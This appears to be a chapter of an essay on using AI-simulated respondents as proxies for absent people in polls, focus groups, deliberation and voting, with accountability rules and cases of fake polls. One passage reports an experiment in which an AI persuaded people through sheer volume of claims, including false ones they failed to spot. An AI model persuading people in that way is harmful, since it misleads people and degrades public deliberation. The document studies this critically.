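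The form of the question also matters. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), a later Verasight study with GPT-5.2, included questions that let people tick every answer that applied. The simulated respondents never ticked 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of people had chosen. Customer surveys often include such questions. If the transport department asked simulated cleaners to tick everything wrong with the bus stop, they might all tick "long waits" and none of them "no lighting". A hospital would be unwise to use simulated respondents to learn about its patients, because on single-answer questions the errors were largest for health care, at 23.4 points on average, and were also large where people reported personal experiences, such as poor medical treatment.

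### Forecasting 14 Senate races

Elections offer a fairer test than most surveys, because the answer arrives on a known date and a model can't have read it beforehand. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive races. They asked GPT-6 Sol how each persona would vote, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. They compared these with polling averages from the same date, using preliminary results:

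| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. It combines the lean that all the forecasts share with the errors particular to each race. Subtracting the square of the lean from the square of the typical error, then taking the square root, leaves the race-specific error. This is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. So about half of the polls' advantage comes from a smaller lean. The remaining gap of 0.9 points over 14 races could easily be luck, as could one extra winner.

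The test therefore doesn't prove that polls are far better. It does weaken the case for replacing them, because the synthetic forecasts did no better than the polls even though they relied on real people's answers. Verasight had calibrated the personas to the 2024 result and to Pew's figures on party identification. If pollsters stopped asking people, the personas would gradually go out of date.

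A campaign also wants to know how different groups of voters lean. The synthetic voters usually got the direction right for each group, but the gaps between groups were too small. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A campaign most needs to understand these groups because it can't guess their views from their party.

### When a party may simulate a focus group

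Parties use focus groups, in which a handful of voters talk through an issue, either to learn how people form opinions by talking to each other or to find out which of, say, three slogans works best. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) bases its advice on this difference.

For the first purpose, they think a party needs real people even when little is at stake. Simulated voters agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority opinions, so a party would learn little about how real disagreements unfold from watching five copies of one model discuss immigration.

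Whether a party may use a simulation of voters to compare slogans depends on what happens if the simulation is wrong. Novelli and colleagues allow simple persona prompts for an internal brainstorm. If the results will affect schedules or spending, the simulation should use data about actual voters, and preferably real people should check it. Before the party pays for advertising or targets voters, it must check with real people. In those cases, the party may use the simulation to help decide what to test next, but not to approve what it sends out.

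*Fake Plastic Voters* offers an argument rather than an experiment, and its thresholds are matters of judgement. In its worked example, a party tests messages A, B and C. The simulation ranks A first and C last, but live groups respond most strongly to B, so the party chooses B. The paper presents this as the method working, and it does work for A and B. But C seems to be dropped before any voter hears it, so a mistake in ranking it would stay hidden, as with the rejected toothpaste.

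Novelli and colleagues understand how parties behave. A faction may be tempted to commission simulations until one supports its policy, much as the transport manager kept questioning the proxy. Novelli and colleagues want the people who interpret a simulation to be different from those who commission it, and they want someone to have the power to demand a human focus group instead. They also worry that staff who stop listening to voters will lose the ability to interpret a silence or a polite yes, and won't be able to regain it during a crisis. They concede that a party that could never afford focus groups might gain from a simulation.

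They would ban some uses however well the simulation works, because greater accuracy makes these uses more harmful. A party shouldn't use simulated voters to design attacks on its opponent's supporters, work out how to discourage a group from voting, or refine disinformation.

Their risk scale omits what the absent people lose, though, and a scale for proxies has to include it. It rates spending and scheduling decisions as moderate risks because a party can usually reverse them. Suppose a party simulates night-shift cleaners, concludes that they don't like canvassers and sends its volunteers elsewhere. The party loses very little, but the cleaners lose a visit at which one of them might have mentioned the unlit stop, and the election is over by the time anyone notices.

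Simulated groups look most useful when they only produce ideas. In an experiment from *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024), ten simulated conservatives described what they would want from a solar panel company, and a model turned the discussion into a 50-word pitch. In 88 percent of cases, real conservatives preferred these pitches to ones the model had written without a group. The experiment did not test pitches based on real focus groups, which might have done even better. But real people chose between the pitches, so they would have rejected a poor one.

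### Interviewing a simulated user

Designers interview people to discover questions they hadn't thought to ask. Kapania and colleagues had 19 researchers, most of them academics, each recreate an interview from one of their own studies with GPT-4 in the participant's place. Several had studied older people, disabled people or Deaf people. Each researcher questioned the model for 30 to 45 minutes and compared its answers with a transcript of the real interview.

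Many researchers were impressed at first because the model raised the same themes as their participants. One who had studied care homes recognised the residents' complaint that they had no say over their routines. It took longer to notice that the model's answers, though long and tidy, contained few actual events. One researcher remarked, "You can have detail without depth." Another, who studied how workers feel about software that manages them, noticed that the simulated worker kept listing benefits that managers believe in but workers rarely see.

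The model's answers also matched whatever the questions assumed. One researcher expected ride-share drivers to complain that their apps gave them too little information, but some real drivers told her they had all they needed. That kind of contradiction can keep a company from building a feature nobody wants. Researchers can also learn more by spending time with people. Occupational therapists first told one researcher that they avoided separating people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day, they admitted that they often had to.

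When the users are disabled, the details missing from a proxy's answers can be the main reason for doing the interview. A researcher who worked on accessibility found that participants seldom listed their needs at the start and often worked them out while describing an ordinary day. The model listed them at once, in the tone of a medical website. Another researcher, who studied transport for people with limited mobility, wrote a detailed persona, and the model's answers repeated it. The answers from the simulated visually impaired person in Wang and colleagues' study had a similar fault.

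These are expert impressions, not measurements. The researchers knew they were talking to a machine, and they interview people for a living. A model newer than GPT-4 would probably tell more convincing stories, but it would be just as hard to tell whether they were true of anyone, and a designer might be less inclined to check.

Most of the 19 could imagine using a model to try out interview questions before meeting participants, but they didn't agree on any use. One warned that even trying out questions this way could focus a project on the wrong subject early on. Suppose the city wants to replace paper tickets on the night bus with an app. A simulated blind cleaner might usefully remind the designer to ask about screen readers. But a designer who watches a real blind cleaner try to buy a ticket at the stop may discover that traffic noise drowns out the screen reader, or that the cleaner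 won't take her phone out there at all.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much evidence a firm or party needs before it relies on a proxy should depend on how much the absent people could lose and whether anyone can undo the decision. Undoing a decision includes repairing the harm it caused. A city that cuts a bus service can reprint the old timetable in a week, but that won't restore the job of a cleaner who lost it because she couldn't get to her second shift. Somebody also has to notice the mistake, and people who never knew that a proxy had spoken for them are unlikely to report one.

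| Use of the proxy | What the absent people could lose | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting survey or interview questions | A chance to raise something the questions miss | Yes, until the survey goes out | None, if people also get an open question |
| Suggesting products or slogans | Very little | Yes | Real people judge the suggestions |
| Shortening a list of similar products | A product that suits a minority | Rarely, because nobody revisits rejected ideas | A good record of ranking similar products it wasn't tuned on, and human tests of some rejects |
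| Estimating how many people will buy | Little, since the firm bears most of the loss | Not once the firm has built the factory | Trial sales |
| Choosing a message for paid political advertising | A campaign that addresses their concerns | Not after election day | Live groups that include the voters the proxy is worst at simulating |
| Replacing paper tickets with an app | Access to the bus | Yes, but people miss buses in the meantime | Disabled cleaners and other riders test the working app, and paper tickets stay until it works for them |
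| Cutting the 3:40 bus | Safety, sleep, perhaps a job | The timetable yes, the job no | The cleaners' own answers |

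## Using a proxy in a live deliberation

The council needs the cleaners' own answers before it cuts the 3:40, but it may still want a proxy in the room while it discusses the plan. The proxy could point out what the people present have overlooked and leave the discussion to them, or simulated cleaners could argue, bargain and vote in place of real ones. Researchers have tried both, and the first has had more encouraging results.

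### Pointing out who is missing

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, describe a tool for groups that lack important perspectives. They had watched students at an earlier assembly try to play people unlike themselves, and struggle. The name comes from a technique in which therapists use an empty chair to represent an absent person. The tool works in four steps:

1. A program transcribes the group's conversation as it happens.
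2. GPT-4o reads the transcript and invents three people whom the decision might affect but whose perspectives are missing. Each gets a short biography, and at least one must have little interest in the assembly's topic.
3. The group picks one of the three. The model then writes, in that person's voice, what they disagree with and what the conversation has left out.
4. If the group wants, the model also writes a question that this person might put to an expert.

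Fulay and Roy tried the tool at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should reduce its carbon emissions. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the environment. Nobody represented the university's staff. In a one-hour session, groups of four or five talked for 30 minutes while the tool only listened. Then a facilitator switched it on, and the students read the biographies aloud and discussed whether to take one person's concerns into account.

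The tool often invented owners of small local businesses. One student said of a simulated owner called Tony that "he can't afford to care about it in that regard". Two groups asked the expert panel questions about small businesses that closely followed the tool's suggestions. The students dropped most of the tool's other questions, and some complained that these were too general or repeated what the group already had.

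In a survey afterwards, the students rated the tool highest for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and lowest for the questions. One student liked getting "blind spots on demand". Another worried that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for them, and suggested that it list missing points without inventing people to make them. Others valued the biographies for making the concerns concrete. One facilitator wanted to present the exercise openly as role play.

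After the assembly, the students also reported more empathy than before for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. But they took part in other discussions that day, and there was no comparison group without the tool, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the tool.

Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether they shared the simulated concerns. One student valued the simulated facilities worker because people in that job know where a campus wastes energy. GPT-4o had no such information about this campus, but the group could probably have found a real facilities worker nearby. The student's remark is a good reason to invite one, and a tool that gives a group that idea is useful even if everything else it wrote is wrong.

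### When an AI disagrees with the group

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues represented absent people by grouping the answers of more than 12,000 participants in a Dutch climate survey into typical viewpoints. During a group's online chat, the AI chose a viewpoint nobody had expressed, looked up evidence for it and posted an objection every few minutes. In a second version, the AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

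Sixteen students discussed home insulation rules and offshore wind power in groups of four, with a different version of the AI for each topic. When the AI looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. When it raised objections, most groups became more moderate, and students said they understood other opinions better, but they didn't report more respect or empathy for those opinions. Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, since four groups are far too few to rule out chance. Becoming more moderate also isn't always an improvement, because a group that leans towards keeping a needed bus service may be right.

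A dissenting AI can also help someone who is in the room but afraid to speak. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

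The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. With the private channel, juniors contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had expected anonymity to protect them. One possible reason is that juniors had to watch the group dismiss their sincere objections as machine-made. In an earlier experiment with an AI devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," but the study found no significant gain in juniors' sense of safety.

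If a cleaner texts the council during the meeting, the chair should read the message aloud and say that it came from a cleaner, without giving a name. If the proxy relayed the message instead, nobody could tell the cleaner's testimony from the proxy's guesses.

Some designers want the proxy to join the conversation. *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025) describes "digital representatives" that listen to policy discussions and reply in a synthetic voice. They were built for Rotterdam, where turnout falls to 21 percent in some areas. People will argue with a proxy that replies, so it matters whether it can take their arguments into account.

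### How to measure whether a group reasons together

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tested groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, healthcare and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The study used 11 model configurations, some with all five agents on one model and others with a mix of models from different companies. Each configuration went through three conditions on each topic, with five repeats, for a total of 1,980 runs. In one condition, the agents filled in a questionnaire twice without discussion. In the other two, they talked for two rounds between questionnaires, with either a basic instruction to deliberate or detailed advice on how to do it well.

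The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, almost as high as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But a high score doesn't show that a discussion affected how anyone thinks.

To test for such an effect, Flechtner used the *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI), which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "people should be able to get home safely from work", and rank the policy options. A group scores well when people with similar reasons reach similar conclusions, and people with different reasons reach different ones. The formula is:

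DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ n) × Σ |c − p|

n is the number of pairs of participants. For each pair, c is the correlation between the two participants' ratings of the considerations, and p is the correlation between their rankings of the options. The formula adds up the absolute differences between c and p.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo discuss four options for the 3:40: keep it, move it to 4:10, drop it on Sundays or drop it altogether. Ben ranks them as Ana does, except that he swaps her top two. Cleo's ranking is the reverse of Ana's.

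| Pair | Reasons (c) | Conclusions (p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cleo | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Cleo | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The gaps add up to 0.6 and there are three pairs, so DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ 3) × 0.6 = 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. Ana and Cleo disagree completely about the bus, but this lowers the group's score only a little because their reasons also differ strongly. If Cleo had shared all of Ana's reasons and still reversed Ana's ranking, the score would have been much lower, and the group would have had a mismatch between reasons and rankings to discuss.

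Five identical agents would get a perfect score without any discussion, because every correlation would be 1. Flechtner therefore also measured the average distance between two participants' full sets of answers.

### Less varied than people, and moving the other way

The comparison uses the answers of 407 people who took part in the real assemblies. The AI figures come from the runs with detailed advice:

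| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in DRI after discussion | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Spread of answers before | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Spread of answers after | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The agents' reasoning improved about 30 percent as much as people's, but the margin of error included no improvement. They did best on the concrete question of the Fremantle bridge. Their scores fell on two questions that are more about values, Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

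At the start, the agents' views were about a third as spread out as the people's. During the discussion, the people's views converged and the agents' views diverged slightly. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly developed different parts of one shared position.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because five copies of a model with the same instructions are likely to agree. But the groups that mixed models from different companies only reached a spread of about 9.5, half the human figure. Flechtner also ran a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, in which each agent received a viewpoint taken from real participants' answers. The spread rose to 27.7, well above the human level, partly because every viewpoint got one of the five seats, however rare it was. On one topic, a seat went to a viewpoint held by only one person out of 29.

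Even with this variety, the agents' DRI didn't improve. Their reasons moved closer together while their conclusions stayed about as far apart as before, whereas in the human assemblies, conclusions had converged more than reasons. The pilot is small, but it suggests that better personas can correct the agents' starting positions without correcting how their views change during discussion.

*AGORA*, by Cho and Wu (2026), simulates public meetings about transit routes. Cho and Wu held the network and the passengers' journeys constant and changed only who attended, from well-off older car owners to people on low incomes who depend on the bus. On average, the final plans differed little, though representative meetings tended to produce fairer ones. This doesn't show that the cleaners' absence hardly matters, because agents that think too much alike would produce similar plans whoever they were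 supposed to be. Cho and Wu offer their simulation as a way to compare procedures, not as a realistic picture of how people behave.

### Changing sides without listening

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a Korean team, Jang, Min and colleagues, looked more closely at why simulated citizens change their minds. They first asked 640 personas eight questions from national surveys. On average, the personas' answers differed from those of the matching group of real people by 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51.

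The personas then debated in groups of six, with three on each side. After three rounds, between 35 and 50 percent had changed sides. Most of this movement didn't depend on what other agents had said, so it is weak evidence of open-mindedness. In a control condition, each agent wrote its contributions without seeing anyone else's, and with five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place.

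Jang and colleagues compared AI agents with a citizens' panel that South Korea convened in 2017 to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57 percent favoured resuming at the start, 59.3 percent after studying the issue and 59.2 percent after the final three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of survey respondents. At the start, between 29 and 89 percent of the agents favoured resuming, depending on the model. After the debate, most agents favoured stopping, whichever of the six models was used, although every model could correctly state the real panel's decision when asked directly.

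The agents were also less likely to accept an argument attributed to "another participant" than the same argument with no source. When the researchers presented it as the agent's own previous statement, between 81 and 93 percent of the agents switched sides.

These agents had only five facts about each person, and their debate was much less thorough than the panel's, which ran for three days with experts and moderators. A more detailed simulation might do better. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using such debates to bring out arguments for people to consider. The agents produced varied reasons on both sides, but the researchers had no data on whether real citizens hold those reasons.

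### Voting for people who stay away

Voting is a simpler task for a proxy than debating, because the proxy only has to choose. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 AI voters for 363 voting scenarios. They based these on three American national elections and a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose local projects to fund.

In the two-way American elections, the AI voters' choices matched people's 84.5 percent of the time. On Aarau's real ballots, which offered many projects, the match was below 6 percent. Yet the two lists of winning projects matched at about 70 percent when the researchers counted the votes by proportional methods.

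The counting method explains much of this difference. Aarau used *equal shares*, which divides the budget equally among voters and spends each person's share only on projects they voted for. A cheap project then needs few supporters, so it tends to win again even when different people vote. When 80 percent of the voters were missing, 84 percent of the winning projects still won, without any AI. A close match between the winners is therefore weak evidence that the AI understood the voters.

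Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI votes could make up for low turnout. They removed the ballots of people whose survey answers suggested little engagement, weak digital skills or low trust, and put AI votes in their place. This restored more of the original result than doing the same for randomly chosen voters.

But everyone in the test had voted, since the researchers needed real ballots for comparison. According to a later summary, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), only 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible voters took part. The 88 percent who didn't may differ from even the least engaged people who did. Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing voters who abstain, and they exclude people who stay away on purpose. If a cleaner boycotts the meeting, a machine that voted in her name would serve her badly.

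### Agents that real people brief and correct

Flechtner concludes that a language model can be a tool for human reasoning on contested questions, but nobody should treat it as a participant whose reasoning has weight of its own. It can translate, summarise evidence or suggest a consideration someone has missed, as long as people judge what counts as a good reason. Councillors who try to persuade the proxy are treating it as a participant.

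Defenders of AI delegates can argue that absent people have no influence otherwise, so even an imperfect delegate may be an improvement. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes delegates that learn from a person's past votes and vote in that person's place when they miss a round. On Habermolt, people can correct the agents they have briefed.

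Flechtner counts Habermolt among the systems his findings challenge, but his evidence doesn't extend to it. Nobody had briefed his agents or could correct them, and he says he didn't test combinations of people and AI. A briefed agent also gets its perspective from the cleaner it represents, so it doesn't have to supply a different one itself. If 40 cleaners each brief an agent well, the agents' positions could be as varied as the cleaners' own.

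The evidence matters more once a briefed agent starts to argue. In the Korean experiments, a one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced how often it changed sides. Without the reminder, agents changed sides for reasons that had little to do with the other speakers. Suppose a cleaner's agent hears that dropping the Sunday bus would pay for lights at the stop. It may hold firm only because its prompt contains a reminder, or give way for reasons unrelated to the argument, so the council doesn't learn what the cleaner would have concluded.

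A briefed agent can still carry a cleaner's position into the meeting and bring the best reply back to her, but it shouldn't change her position. Researchers could test whether it could ever do more by putting cleaners and their agents through the same discussion separately, then comparing which of them changed position and why.

### Why the proxy should say little

Even a proxy without a vote can have too much influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a human tried to change someone's view on a political issue by text message. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters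 did.

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were very poor at noticing which partners had made false claims.

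These systems had instructions to persuade, and they talked to one person at a time. A proxy that only raises questions at a public meeting would probably move people less, but it can also produce more claims than anyone can check. *The Empty Chair* asks its model for three passages of about 150 words from each simulated person. That is more than a resident can answer in two minutes at the microphone, and a cleaner who isn't at the meeting has no chance to respond.

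Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if the council votes on the timetable the same evening, the effect won't have had time to fade. Labelling the messages as AI-generated won't solve the problem either, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, earlier research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

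### Rules for the room

A council that wants to use a proxy for the cleaners could follow this procedure:

1. *Let people speak first.* The councillors and residents discuss the plan without the proxy, as the students did for their first half hour. Each councillor then writes down which option they prefer. If a cleaner can come or phone in, the chair hears from the cleaner and leaves the proxy off, to avoid displacement.
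2. *Label every point.* The screen shows "Computer-generated guess. No cleaner has said this." The chair also says so aloud, because people who look up halfway through may miss a notice at the start. Messages from real cleaners appear separately.
3. *Turn points into short questions.* The proxy gives one point at a time, in no more than 50 words and without "we". "Has anyone asked the cleaners how safe the stop is?" is acceptable. "We feel unsafe at the stop" isn't, even if it later turns out to be true.
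4. *Check the questions with the group.* The chair gives each question to a named person, who takes it to real cleaners by an agreed date. If the answer could change the decision, the council waits for it.
5. *Give the proxy no vote.* It doesn't count towards a majority or a consensus, and it doesn't bargain. If a councillor objects to one of its points, the proxy doesn't argue back. The objection goes to the cleaners along with the question.
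6. *Record what changed.* The councillors write down their preferences again after hearing the proxy, and the minutes list each point it raised, what the cleaners said about it and what the council did as a result.

An entry might read: "The proxy asked whether the stop was safe, which nobody had raised. The planner phoned 12 cleaners, and nine said it was too dark. The council added lights to the plan." Another might record that three councillors changed their preference after hearing a point that the cleaners later rejected. In that case, the council should discuss the decision again.

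After a few meetings, the record will show how many of the proxy's points were both new to the council and important to the cleaners.

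## Answering for what the proxy said

Suppose the council ignores those rules. The planner reads out the proxy's answer, the clerk writes "night-shift cleaners accept a 4:10 bus" in the minutes, and the council votes to move the 3:40 bus. Rosa, an office cleaner who has never heard of the proxy, finds out from the local newspaper. If a union officer had made the statement, she could ring him, argue with him in front of their colleagues and vote against him in the spring. The model can produce an apology on request, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose, so somebody else has to answer to Rosa for what it said.

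### Polls that nobody answered

Heartland Forward (2026), an American policy non-profit, announced in March that "Americans are united on maternal health", based on a poll of respondents that a company called Aaru had simulated. According to the press release, 88 percent of Americans saw deaths from pregnancy and childbirth as a serious problem, and nearly 60 percent reported complications that they or someone they knew had been through. Heartland Forward named the method at the end of the release, as "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". Few readers would guess from this that no adults took part.

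Heartland Forward's summary of results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), explains the simulation more clearly but still refers to "respondents". It reports that 51.1 percent of Black respondents were extremely concerned, compared with 28.8 percent of white respondents. It also presents Aaru's approach as free from bias, although the Pew Research Center found especially large errors for Black adults when it tested synthetic surveys.

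The news site Axios, which had neither commissioned nor run the simulation, covered the findings. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, pointed out in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that the article looked like a report on any other poll. Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification, according to Weatherby and Recht in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, so it ended up explaining the simulation to the public.

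In July, the same campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 real voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77 percent said maternal health in America needed to improve. The question differed from the one used in the simulation, so the result doesn't show whether the simulated 88 percent was accurate. Even a perfect match would not have made the March announcement true, because the announcement described what people had said when nobody had asked them.

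Two other American cases from 2026 involved invented poll numbers, whether or not an AI helped to invent them. In August, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published a poll that put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, almost 12 points ahead of her rival. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), Bass cited the poll in a post as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", then deleted the post when the poll turned out to be fake. Median had also put one candidate for governor of Wisconsin 23 points ahead in a primary that she lost by half a point. *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the firm admitted the fabrication to the Los Angeles Times, called it a "social experiment" and closed its website. A 21-year-old recent graduate only later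 told The Guardian that he was behind it.

In October, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had no real data behind most of its releases. Its numbers had already reached several of the main poll trackers, including The New York Times's. The fraud came out because Wedgewood had shared raw data with FiftyPlusOne, which investigated it and asked the firm for comment (Innovating for the Public Good, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). Another tracker, Decision Desk HQ, then removed 17 Wedgewood polls. By then, the firm's figures had also appeared in AI chatbots' answers about 15 election races.

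In *‘It killed us’*, Shmilovitz (2026) reports that a Michigan candidate for the Senate says false poll numbers drove donors away and contributed to her withdrawal. Deleting the poll from a tracker would not bring back her donors or put her back in the race.

### What the rules require

In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, amended their ethics code to cover simulated respondents. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers must identify AI-generated cases and shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". If they mix simulated and human answers, they must say so and give the number of human responses. They must also explain how they generated the answers and disclose their instructions to chatbots, which for the bus proxy would include the persona prompt.

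The most useful provision for Rosa requires researchers to correct their own errors and any distortion of their findings by a client. If the false claim was public, they must correct it in a forum "as similar as possible" to the original. A department that followed this standard would read its correction aloud at the next council meeting rather than just post it on a web page.

The code also states that simulated people are not research participants, which AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists as new language. This is correct, but it has an awkward result. The code sets out duties to participants, clients, the public and the profession. Participants are entitled to honest answers about the research and can withdraw from it. When a simulation replaces them, nobody has those rights, and researchers owe the people it describes only what they owe the public. *Responsible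 AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), by an AAPOR task force, takes a similar approach, assessing AI by its effect on survey error and on the protection of human subjects. Rosa is not a subject of the simulation, since nobody collected anything from her.

AAPOR expects all pollsters to follow its code, but only its members have pledged to do so. The day after Wedgewood's admission, AAPOR (2026) strongly condemned the fabrication of polling data. Condemnation can hurt a firm that wants a future in polling, but it does little to one that only meant to run an experiment. The code applies to studies of public opinion, so it probably doesn't cover a single simulated cleaner answering questions at a meeting.

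Market researchers are working on the same problem. Writing for the Insights Association, an industry body, Courtright says in *Code in Action* that interest in synthetic data has changed significantly over the past two years. Much of this work stays inside companies, where a disclosure rule can protect the client who pays for the research but not shoppers who never see the research.

Some organisations have set stricter rules for themselves. According to Deane, the Pew Research Center rules out synthetic public opinion, holds humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of its work, and describes any meaningful use of AI in a report's methodology section. FiftyPlusOne excludes synthetic polls from its averages, including those that blend simulated and human answers, partly because it fears a loop in which polls draw on synthetic data that came from polls. These policies protect the organisations'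 own readers but don't apply to other organisations.

Two laws cover parts of the problem. One is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials, which forbids businesses to create a testimonial that misrepresents whether the customer exists or has used the product. A toothpaste company therefore can't use a simulated shopper's praise in an advertisement as though it came from a real customer. It can still consult simulated shoppers privately and cancel a product because of their answers. The rule is unlikely to help Rosa, because a city that quotes simulated cleaners about a timetable isn't selling them anything.

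The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. Under both, the audience learns that a machine produced the words, but nobody has to tell the cleaners that a machine has spoken in their name. A clerk who turned the proxy's answer into official minutes might also fall under the exception for reviewed text.

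### Representatives who don't know they are representing

A software company might say that it sold the city a chatbot and never agreed to represent any cleaners. Writing about human representatives in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, Salkin argues that their duties come from their power to influence an audience, so the duties can arise without their agreement. People who don't know they hold the role usually aren't to blame for neglecting it, unless they should have known.

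That excuse may work for the maker of a general chatbot if a planner privately asks the chatbot to answer as a cleaner. It doesn't work for a company that advertises a way to "hear from any community in minutes". Salkin also thinks that offering to represent a group creates stronger duties, because the group and others come to expect the representative to do the job well and may leave it to them. If the department cancels its visits to the bus depot because it has bought the proxy, it has left the job to the company.

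Salkin allows conscripted people to refuse the duties when the audience's reasons for choosing them are demeaning or when the work would be too burdensome. A Black student who is tired of being asked to speak for every Black student can often refuse on these grounds, unless the group urgently needs that student in particular. But a representative who has accepted personal benefits from the role has a weaker case for refusing. Salkin imagines that Ambor's newspaper column about Black students wins her a lucrative book deal. Subscription fees benefit a software company in the same way.

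Salkin thinks a conscript who has significant influence and no good reason to refuse may have a duty to *disavow* the role, for example by saying "I am speaking for only myself". A company or department can hardly call this a burden, since it takes only a sentence. The company or department should disavow the proxy whenever an audience treats the proxy as having more authority than the cleaners gave it.

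Disavowing the role doesn't end it, though, because only the audience can take it away. If the clerk still records the proxy's answer as the cleaners' own, someone from the department has to tell the chair, ask for the minutes to be changed, and suggest a person better placed to speak, such as the union officer.

### Deployer, asker, audience or design

The deployer is the strongest candidate for answering to the represented group. It decided to use the proxy, controls the persona prompt and the logs, and can switch the system off. It is also usually easy to find and has money to pay compensation. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Rosa is in a harder position than that customer, who had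 used the chatbot himself and could show what he lost by relying on it. She never spoke to the proxy, and only the councillors relied on it.

A deployer can disappear, as Median Strategies did when it closed its website. The city should therefore refuse to use a proxy unless a named person will answer for it for as long as decisions based on it remain in force. If the deployer is a software company, it may also never find out that the asker quoted only the convenient answers.

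The asker should answer for choices such as the wording of the question and any change to the persona. But a junior planner who put the question may have been following orders, and has no power to reopen a council vote. If the planner were solely responsible, the department could discipline them and leave the timetable unchanged.

The audience has duties too. Salkin wants people to recognise that they can turn someone into a representative, notice when they tend to do it, and consider whether they should. An audience that does this without realising may still be to blame for never having thought about it. Only the councillors can stop treating the proxy as the cleaners' voice or vote again. Yet FiftyPlusOne, a more careful audience than most, carried Wedgewood's polls before it exposed them. It is fair to hold the councillors responsible for not asking whether any cleaner had been involved,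 but not for believing a department that lied about it.

Building the duties into the software is attractive because it works even when everyone is tired. The system can block the word "we", attach the number of attempts to every quotation and keep a log that nobody can edit. These are good ways to carry out a duty, but the software can't decide whether the council wronged Rosa. Someone also chose these features and can remove them.

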